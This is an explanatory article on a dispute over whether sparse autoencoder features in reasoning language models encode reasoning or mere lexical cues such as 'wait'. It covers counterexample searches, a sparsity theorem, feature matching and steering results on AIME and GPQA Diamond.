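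Some of the false positives are less convincing. One for the same feature begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", then describes looking up the recommended pressure and finding the tyre that looks low. This is a plan whose steps depend on one another, and the paper's definition of reasoning, at least in the January version, includes deliberative planning. Another feature responded to "First, I need to catch my breath", which is a much clearer false positive.

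Gemini's interpretations also wrongly attribute some activations to later text. Gemini describes feature 13167 as a detector for "First, I need to" that fires on "I", but "need to" comes after "I" and can't affect the activation there. It says feature 791 fires on the comma just before "I need to" or "I must". The cause must be the comma or something earlier, such as "First" or "To answer this question", and the feature may help the model predict the "I". The verdict that neither feature encodes reasoning may be right, but the replacement descriptions would mislead anyone who used them.

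Like close negatives, these counterexamples show that exceptions exist but not how common they are, so a feature that fired on nearly all reasoning could still fail this stage. A paraphrase also changes dozens of words at once, so if a feature doesn't fire on it, we can't tell which of the lost words mattered. A control paraphrase that kept the suspected phrase would narrow this down.

### Why sparsity might favour a cue

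The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect features for cues. SAE training penalises activity. A cue such as "wait" adds roughly the same direction to the model's internal state each time, so a single feature can represent it with little penalty. Reasoning about fractions and reasoning about database queries have less in common, so their content is spread thinly over many directions. The penalty subtracts a fixed amount from every direction, which barely affects the cue but entirely removes most of the small amounts of reasoning content.

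In the simplified model, the state is a cue of fixed strength a plus varied content with an average squared size of b², spread evenly and randomly over n directions. If the penalty has strength λ, the best sparse code keeps a − λ/2 of the cue. The average squared size of the varied content that it keeps is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

When a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the code keeps 0.9 of the cue regardless of n. It keeps at most 48% of the varied content with 100 directions and at most 0.3% with 900. A second theorem gives a similar bound for TopK SAEs.

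The derivation is sound, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the content is spread evenly. If reasoning consists of a few recurring operations, such as checking a result or ruling out a case, then each operation could have its own stable direction, and the SAE would keep it just as it keeps "wait". The derivation also assumes that all the directions are at right angles, which is impossible for an SAE with more features than the state has dimensions. Finally, it assumes that the SAE already has the right directions and doesn't have to learn them. The theorem therefore explains how a cue could displace reasoning if reasoning is diffuse, but whether reasoning is diffuse in a real model has to be tested empirically.

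### How much the definition decides

The paper defines a genuine reasoning feature as one that fires reliably on reasoning in different subjects and much less on other text, ignores phrases that merely accompany reasoning, and stays stable when someone rewrites the reasoning in another style. The researchers acknowledge that this definition is intentionally strict.

This standard is stricter than the one usually applied to features for other subjects. Inserting "airport" and "luggage" into a recipe would probably activate a travel feature, but few people would conclude that the feature has nothing to do with travel, because the words are evidence of the topic. Similarly, "wait" is evidence that a writer is reconsidering, so a feature that tracked reconsideration might well respond to it, and would then fail the definition's second condition. Running the whole procedure on a feature with an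 accepted abstract meaning would help show whether any feature can pass.

On the other hand, saying that a feature encodes reasoning is a strong claim, because it suggests that the feature responds to more than the vocabulary of reasoning. Anyone who wants to monitor a model's reasoning needs a feature that still works when the model phrases things differently. A monitor that relied on vocabulary would miss the banana paraphrase.

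The researchers limit their conclusion to individual features with a single meaning. They don't rule out features that respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or reasoning spread across many features. They note that Gemini's search for confounds isn't exhaustive, and they recommend treating a contrast between two kinds of text as a hypothesis to test.

Galichin and colleagues don't respond to these tests in the 2026 conference version of their paper, probably because they wrote it before the critique appeared. The paper lists December 2025 as the access date for some online sources, and the first version of the critique is from January 2026. The paper does contain two results that could serve as a defence.

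Galichin and colleagues looked for close matches to their 46 reasoning features in SAEs for the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found none. After they trained the SAE further on reasoning text, still using the base model, 4% had a match. When they used both reasoning text and the reasoning model, 51% or 60% did, depending on the order of training. A plain detector for "maybe" should exist in the base model too, so these results count against the simplest lexical explanation. But a model that has learned to write "wait" at particular moments may also represent the word differently, and the SAE would then need a new feature for the same cue. Galichin and colleagues add that their threshold for a match could miss features whose direction shifted during training.

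The other result comes from steering, which means increasing a feature's activation while the model writes. Amplifying feature 61104 raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems out of 30. Galichin and colleagues had first screened all 46 features on another benchmark, where 9 raised the score by at least half a point and 8 lowered it by up to 4 points. They then tested only the nine best, so some of the later gains may be luck.

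The critique includes its own small steering test of the top three features at layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. In the January version, AIME scores went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with the three features, and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The paper describes these changes as minimal or slight, which is hard to reconcile with a 24-point loss on GPQA Diamond. The two experiments used different models and features, so they don't contradict each other.

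Amplifying a feature that promotes "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often and may raise its scores, but neither effect shows what activates the feature. Earlier work found that inserting "wait" where a model would otherwise stop thinking can improve its answers. Amplifying a feature that only detects and promotes the word could therefore raise scores as much as amplifying one that encodes reasoning.

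A more direct test would be to run the counterexample search on the 46 features themselves. The critique used the same SAE but selected features by a contrastive method, so its top 100 may include only some of the 46. According to the January version, the search takes about two hours per configuration on a single graphics processor.
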